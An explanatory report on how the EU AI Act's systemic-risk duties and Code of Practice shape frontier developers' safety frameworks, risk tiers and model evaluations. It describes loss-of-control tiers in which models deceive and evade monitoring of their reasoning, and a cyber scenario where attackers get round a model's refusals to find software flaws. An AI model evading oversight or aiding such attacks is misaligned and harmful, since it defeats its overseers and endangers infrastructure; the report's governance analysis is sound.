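# How the EU's systemic-risk rules for general-purpose AI shape frontier developers' safety documents and model releases

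## What the EU rules require and whom they bind

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles cover AI systems that companies and public bodies use for particular purposes, such as hiring or border control. Chapter V covers the large underlying models that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral train once and offer for many purposes. Developers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties under that chapter. They must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, supervises these developers through its AI Office.

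Some of these companies had published safety policies before the EU duties began, and California has had its own frontier AI law, with overlapping requirements, since January 2026. A new safety document is therefore not by itself evidence that the developer wrote it because of EU law. Judging whether it did depends on knowing what the EU rules require, whom they bind, and when they began to apply.

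### Which models count

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream products. The definition excludes a model used only for research or prototyping until the developer places it on the market.

Because "significant generality" cannot be measured directly, the Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, individual additions and multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, on a large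 amount of data takes roughly this much computation. The Commission allows exceptions, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if its abilities are unusually broad. The guidelines are not binding on providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

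A much smaller group is general-purpose models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" from here on). The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities" and can spread at scale along the chain of products that use them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

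The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute is again the stand-in for capability, and the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

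Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens (the word fragments that the model learns from). The six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, plus about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

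6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the threshold, so the presumption applies. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data, the result is 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token, which are a fraction of the total. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token, comes out at about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same 15 trillion tokens, well under the 10^25 threshold however capable the model is. The formula can also understate the compute that counts towards the threshold, because it covers only the main training run. Recital 111 of the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data,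 so a developer whose main run ends just below 10^25 FLOP can cross the threshold afterwards.

The Commission can also designate a capable model below the 10^25 training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users (annex to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). The Commission must also amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but had not done so as of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

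A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it, which can happen while training is still under way. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a successful argument lifts the duties only from the moment the provider learns of the decision. If the argument fails, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

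### Who is a provider

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has someone develop it) and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based, but a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A Californian developer that offers its model to customers in the EU is a provider, as is Mistral in Paris.

"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business. The European Commission reads the phrase broadly, to include offering the model through an API (a connection through which other companies' software can use the model), a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it. Using a model only in-house can also count, if the internal process it is used for is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others, or affects the rights of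 people in the EU.

The rules don't bind most companies that adapt someone else's model. The Commission treats these companies as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that threshold would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and hardly any customer fine-tunes on that scale.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for all general-purpose providers: keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A free and open-source licence can remove the first two duties, but not for systemic-risk models. Providers of those models must meet all four duties, plus the additional ones for systemic-risk models, even if they release the model under such a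 licence.

### The four duties and the ten commitments

Those additional duties are in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. In plain words, the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour, and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
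- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities where appropriate;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The article contains little more than that. It does not specify how much testing is enough, when a risk is low enough to accept, or what "adequate" security must withstand. A company could satisfy a loose reading of those four lines with very little documentation.

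The Code of Practice, which Article 56 provides for, sets out the rules in more detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC (*European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which is only for providers of systemic-risk models, turns the four duties into ten commitments.

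| Commitment | What a signatory undertakes to do | Article 55 duty it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a document on how it manages systemic risks across its models | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| 2. Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks a model could pose | Risk assessment |
| 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate each risk and keep monitoring after release | Evaluation, risk assessment |
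| 4. Risk acceptance | Define acceptable risk and decide on that basis whether to proceed | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Build in safeguards over the model's whole life | Risk mitigation |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | Cybersecurity |
| 7. Model Reports | Show the AI Office, model by model, how it applied the Framework and why release is justified | Risk assessment and mitigation |
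| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk inside the company | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| 9. Serious incident reporting | Track incidents and report them to the AI Office | Incident reporting |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports | All four |

The pairings in the last column are inferred from the subject of each commitment, and a lawyer could pair some of them differently. Still, the table shows that much of the apparatus comes from the Code. Article 55 does not mention a Framework or a Model Report. It requires mitigation but does not spell out a decision on whether to go ahead with a model, which is the subject of the fourth commitment. The Act alone therefore does not explain why a developer would write a Framework with acceptance criteria. The developer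 has either signed the Code or has some other reason.

The Code also names four risks that every signatory must examine for every systemic-risk model. The first is that a model helps people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, for instance by making it easier for a malicious person without specialist training to obtain or build a weapon. The second is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, where a model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

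The four systemic risks are a minimum. Under the second commitment, a signatory must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether its model poses them.

### What signing gives a company

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signature is not yet compliance. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a signal of "intent to adhere". The legal work comes from actually adhering. Under Article 55(2) providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet the four duties, until a harmonised standard is available. (A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request.)

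Some commentators wrongly say that signing the code of practice brings a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, the phrase means that authorities must start by assuming that whoever meets the standard also meets the law. Article 55(2) uses it in a separate sentence about harmonised standards, and the presumption applies only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Article 53(4) has the same structure for the basic duties.

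The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act this summer. Its recital 41 says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital creates no rule of its own, but this one agrees with the plain wording of the articles.

Signatories get a way to demonstrate compliance that the regulator has already accepted. The European Commission states on its page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. A signatory therefore has to show only that it has followed the Code, not that the Code's method is suitable. A company that has not signed has the same duties but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to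 assess. According to the Commission, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty. They also get a smaller benefit under Article 101, which requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The AI Office also gave signatories some leeway in the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. It promised to treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment during that period as acting in good faith, and not as having broken the Code. Nothing in the Act prevents the Commission from concluding that a signatory has fallen short.

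### Who signed, and who did not

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The list was longer at first. Euronews reported some 26 initial signatories in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and the Commission's page does not explain the difference.

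The Commission says a "small number" of providers need the Safety and Security chapter, and the chapter's ten commitments do not yet apply to signatories without a systemic-risk model. The signatories that matter for frontier safety are mainly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has taken on all ten commitments, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

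Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and it is still absent from the list of signatories. It does not have to produce a Framework or a Model Report under those names, but if it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it must still comply with all of Article 55 and satisfy the Commission in some other way. The same would apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of large open models, which are not on the list either. Even so, the Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

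### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, with fines or otherwise, until 2 August 2026. A company that ignored Article 55 during that first year was still breaking the law. The AI Office was already receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them.

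Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if they placed it on the market before 2 August 2025. Newer models get no such grace period. A developer that publishes nothing about an older model may therefore be acting lawfully until August 2027.

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. It left Articles 51 to 55, the August 2025 start date and the August 2027 deadline for older models unchanged. Its only change affecting the Code was to remove from Article 56(6) the Commission's option to approve a code by an implementing act (a binding legal decision) and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

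Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice", although the approval procedure in Article 56(6) has been removed. Recital 41 addresses this by saying that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which covers authorised representatives, when it evidently means Article 55(2). The existing Code is unaffected because it had already received a positive assessment.

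The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It gave no such delay to providers of systemic-risk models, whose obligations are in a different chapter of the Act.

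## Safety frameworks: from company policy to legal document

Safety frameworks are older than the laws that now require them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The early frameworks used if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards before going any further.

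The EU adopted the safety framework from existing company practice. Anthropic (2026) says that voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform the EU's Code and California's frontier AI law. The best evidence of EU influence is therefore any passage that a company would be unlikely to write unless its lawyers were working through the Code.

### What the Code requires of a Framework

The full text of the Code is in *AI Act Documents*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Commitment 1 requires the Framework to be "state-of-the-art". For each systemic risk, the company must define measurable risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, unless it is one of the Code's four named risks: chemical, biological,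 radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

After setting the tiers, the company must explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method for each risk and for the overall risk. It must leave a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what a model can do, the model may improve after the tests, and attackers may find ways round the safeguards. The Framework must also outline the safeguards and security that the company would need at each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a time range, but the company must state its assumptions.

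The tiers matter because Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This amounts to a pledge to pause, with no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But each company writes its own criteria, and the Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

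A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download. The Framework must also describe who is responsible for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), this covers every level of the organisation, including the people who oversee, own and monitor the risk and those who check the work. The company must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process.

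A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. If a developer learns on 1 March that a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission and, if it uses all of that time, until 12 April to confirm its Framework. If it wants to release the model on 20 April, the two-week rule moves the confirmation deadline up to 6 April. The developer must give the AI Office access to the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it.

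After that, the company must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, counting from when the model was placed on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate or its staff are not following it. A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved another company's similar model. The assessment must cover each time the company departed from the Framework and why. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.

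The EU Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their Frameworks, and only where necessary. California's law requires large developers to publish the frameworks themselves, so some of the public information about compliance with the EU Code is available because of California's law.

### A Framework written from the Code

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has drafted a Framework for an imaginary developer. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is in the public domain, so any company can copy it. The 13 August 2025 version draws mainly on the Code. The 18 November revision added California's requirements and a key showing which passages derive from the Code, which derive from California's law, and which come directly from neither.

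The August draft gives an example of a measurable tier. For cyber offence, METR sets the threshold at a model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing its weights (the model's parameters). Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced cyber capabilities. The Code requires lighter tests during development. METR's November draft schedules them at each doubling of effective compute (raw computation adjusted for better training methods), after each later training phase, and before new teams get access.

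As METR points out, none of these particular choices is in the Code, and a developer could choose others. METR also says it does not believe that its example is state of the art, or that following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. So in METR's judgement, a company could put something under every heading that the Code requires and still have a Framework that is not good enough.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

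OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. When it published a separate document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that California law requires, but in the EU it is only the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, which the AI Office must be able to read in full. The confidential version may therefore cover things that the summary omits.

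The Code's influence on OpenAI's new document is easy to see. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and leaves areas such as long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risk for further research. The new document uses the Code's four risk categories, and defines cyber offence and CBRN risk in almost the Code's own words. It also names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk there. It promises an annual assessment of the Framework and a plan to correct any departure from the Code. No Californian statute would lead a company to write those passages. But OpenAI presents all this as a description of its current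 processes, so the document is good evidence that EU law changed what OpenAI put in writing, and much weaker evidence that it changed what the staff do.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures come from California's law, and the EU definition of systemic risk has none. OpenAI says it uses "systemic" to cover both laws' definitions. Because its definition introduces the figures with "including", harms below them can also count. Still, a single-incident test suits an explosion or an epidemic better than gradual damage to fundamental rights or to society, which the EU definition also covers.

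For three of the four risks, OpenAI sets out tiers:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help no better than public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
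| CBRN | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at about expert level on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

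OpenAI calls the cyber tiers "measurable thresholds". It sets pass marks for its tests in advance, but they are not in the public document, and OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outsider could check a model against METR's eight-hour line, but not against "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 is the highest tier, so if a model reached it, OpenAI would have to write a fourth to meet the Code's requirement for a tier that has not yet been reached.

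Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that it can address risks such as influence operations better by monitoring how people use a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That may well be right as a matter of engineering, but the Code requires tiers for this risk, as well as estimates of the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk a signatory identifies. OpenAI writes that it currently makes such estimates for the other three risks. It is harder to attribute this gap to the document being a summary, because here OpenAI is describing its practice. Unless the confidential Framework contains something quite different, OpenAI does not yet do everything it committed to when it signed the Code.

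The public text also doesn't estimate when OpenAI will reach higher tiers, list the safeguards for each tier, or state which attackers its security should withstand. All of these belong in a signatory's risk management under the Code, and the AI Office may have them. OpenAI clearly states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further safeguards bring the risk down. But it applies the document to released models and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, whereas Measure 4.2 also covers the decision to continue developing a model.

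### Anthropic's split, and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic had separated its legal and voluntary documents five months earlier. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, and presented it as its response to that law "and other regulatory requirements", without mentioning the EU. Anthropic did not say publicly until February 2026 that it also used the document to address the EU Code. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and its Transparency Hub of July 2026 adds harmful manipulation. Anthropic says the framework also sets out capability tiers for these risks and describes how the company protects its model weights and responds to incidents.

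Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stayed voluntary. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on its top priorities "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". The company uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the policy and leaves the statutory definitions to its compliance documents.

Version 3.0 also dropped the policy's best-known promise, that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below an acceptable level. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. The new version separates Anthropic's own commitments, which hold regardless of what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Most of the stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model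 weights, are now recommendations.

Anthropic's remaining pledge to delay depends on its competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. It has made no promise to delay in what seems the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless.

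One reason Anthropic gives is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did not persuade governments or competitors to act as it had hoped. It adds that some of the security the highest levels would have required may be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

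Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later partly accepted it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they note that the old pledge was always conditional. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It also added public Risk Reports, which explain why it went ahead with its models, and a roadmap of safety goals by which outsiders can judge it.

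Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes some rewritten thresholds. One now depends on whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The policy still separates company plans from industry recommendations.

The Code still applies to Anthropic after it dropped the voluntary pledge. Under Commitment 4, the company has undertaken not to proceed with a systemic-risk model unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. Its voluntary policy allows it to weigh risks against benefits and consider how much risk other companies' models already create, but Commitment 4 does not provide for such weighing. In principle, Anthropic's legal undertaking is therefore now stricter than its voluntary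 one on the point that caused the most controversy. How much stricter depends on the acceptance criteria in its Framework and on whether the AI Office would object to lenient ones.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and the others

No other large developer has published a document that explains its own legal role as fully as OpenAI's does. The table lists the main public frameworks in date order. For Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, it gives the versions in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison.

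| Document | Date of version | Connection with EU law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Earlier than the final Code |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | Four days after the Code, which Meta refused to sign |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Google signed the whole Code |
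| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025 | Written for California's law; Anthropic also cites it for the EU Code |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Names the AI Act and the Code |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Voluntary; leaves legal duties to other documents |

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, thresholds much like the Code's tiers. They cover misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), machine-learning research and, in a more exploratory way, misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This list is close to the Code's, and this version of the framework came out ten weeks after the Code. However, the timing alone is weak evidence that the Code shaped it, because Google DeepMind introduced its first framework of this type soon after Anthropic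 did.

The dates are even weaker evidence of EU influence on xAI and Meta. xAI's framework came 18 days after the EU duties began, and Meta released a new version of its own in the same week that the Commission published the Code, which Meta refused to sign. Companies were also acting on promises they had made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where many developers' frameworks originated.

As signatories, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral must each give the AI Office an unredacted Framework if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The Framework must set risk tiers and acceptance criteria for all four named risks. Signatories have to publish a summary only under certain conditions, so a company that has published nothing may still have a Framework, and the AI Office may hold a better document than a company's older public policy.

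### How much the frameworks promise

A framework can have all the right headings and still commit the company to very little. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed the substance of 12 companies' frameworks by scoring them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations and their reasoning.

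Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do far better by adopting practices already in use. The gap between this best-practice score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. It was narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 39% against 17%, perhaps because the whole industry still lacks good methods for this.

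Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" where they should have given a probability or a number. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already thought of. Most also left themselves discretion over important steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail. Three companies, including Microsoft, scored 25% for mentioning something similar.

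These scores do not measure compliance with the Code. A nuclear regulator's expectations are a demanding standard for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they judged whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that a company may do more or less than it writes. But the Code is meant to close several of the gaps they found. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, named responsibilities, and a changelog with reasons. The changelog matters because the researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

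The study dates from 2025, so its scores do not cover OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework or version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI now promises to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update, which would count in its favour. Anthropic has kept the role that earned it 75%, but it would probably lose marks on other criteria, since the researchers think a framework should commit a company to pausing when it cannot put adequate controls in place.

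### Do legal frameworks let voluntary ones loosen?

The 2025 scores are for frameworks that companies mostly wrote for themselves. Now that regulators read them, companies have a reason to be more careful about what they promise. As Stelling and colleagues point out, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The Code requires signatories to record their own departures from their Frameworks. A cautious lawyer would therefore put as little as possible in the legal document and leave the ambitious goals in a voluntary one, where they cannot be enforced. The risk is that the company could then weaken the voluntary document more easily, because it could always point to the legal one.

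Some of the evidence fits. OpenAI describes its new framework as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause and wrote in the same revision that the goals in its new roadmap "are not hard commitments". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had called the Code's safety chapter "a minimum standard of practice" in the month it came out.

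The order of events does not show causation, however. Anthropic blamed competition and slow government action, which is a complaint about too little law. A company's account of its own motives may be unreliable, but SaferAI's finding that commitments had weakened over time gives this one some support. Companies were already loosening their policies before Anthropic and OpenAI separated the legal documents from the voluntary ones.

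The legal documents go further than the voluntary ones in some areas. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, radiological threats and nuclear threats, none of which has a threshold in its current voluntary policy. OpenAI's legal framework at least acknowledges harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The voluntary documents go further in other areas. Anthropic's has a threshold for the automation of AI research, and OpenAI's does not depend on a legal compute threshold.

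Anthropic responded to this worry in December 2025 by arguing that a legal duty stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies. It does prevent them from doing so quietly, but a company can still weaken its framework openly by publishing a new version and listing the changes.

The Code contains one obstacle to a deliberately minimal Framework. Its glossary, which METR quotes, defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Read literally, this bars a signatory from keeping its best methods for managing systemic risk in a voluntary policy while giving the AI Office something more modest. Whether the requirement has any force depends on how the AI Office applies it to the full Frameworks, which the public cannot see.

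## Safety evaluations and outside evaluators

A Framework sets out what a company must do once a model reaches a given risk tier, and testing is needed to find out which tier it has reached. The Code describes in some detail how hard testers must try to bring out dangerous abilities, how long they should have, and when people from outside the company must test the model too. CSET called the safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

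### The steps, with cyber offence as the example

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text, including the full procedure. A signatory must carry out the procedure before placing a model on the market, and again if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds.

The company first lists the systemic risks that its model might pose. The Code's examples range from major accidents to public mental health and the concentration of power. For each possible risk, the company considers how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. It also looks for the source of the risk, which may be an ability of the model, a tendency such as deceiving people, or the tools it can use. Cyber offence is one of the four named risks, so every signatory must carry it through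 the remaining steps.

The company then writes scenarios of how the harm would happen. One might describe a small criminal group that wants to shut down several electricity companies and demand a ransom. The group has competent programmers but nobody who can discover unknown flaws in software. It gets round the model's refusals, has the model find a flaw in a program that all the companies use, and runs many copies of the model at once. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and this choice greatly affects the testing. For the criminal group, the tests must show whether the model can stand in for the missing expert. If the attacker were a state agency, which already has such experts, the tests would have to measure how much time the model saves them.

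Before testing, the company gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks, expert opinion and the abilities of rival models. It then runs the evaluations, which must be at least "state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted.

The most demanding rule here concerns elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the kind of tools it will have in real use. For the electricity scenario, they would have to give the model hacking software, let it work for a long time, and try versions of it that do not refuse, rather than rely on a multiple-choice quiz on network security.

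The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a test of roughly this kind. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on a simulated company network and did not plant a route into it. It expected no model released in 2026 to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, which the criminal group could easily afford. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

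The model may sometimes fail, even though it succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters for a release decision. It matters much more whether the simulated network resembles that of a real electricity company, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. The Code calls this external validity and requires it of every evaluation, along with results that are accurate within the test itself and that others can reproduce.

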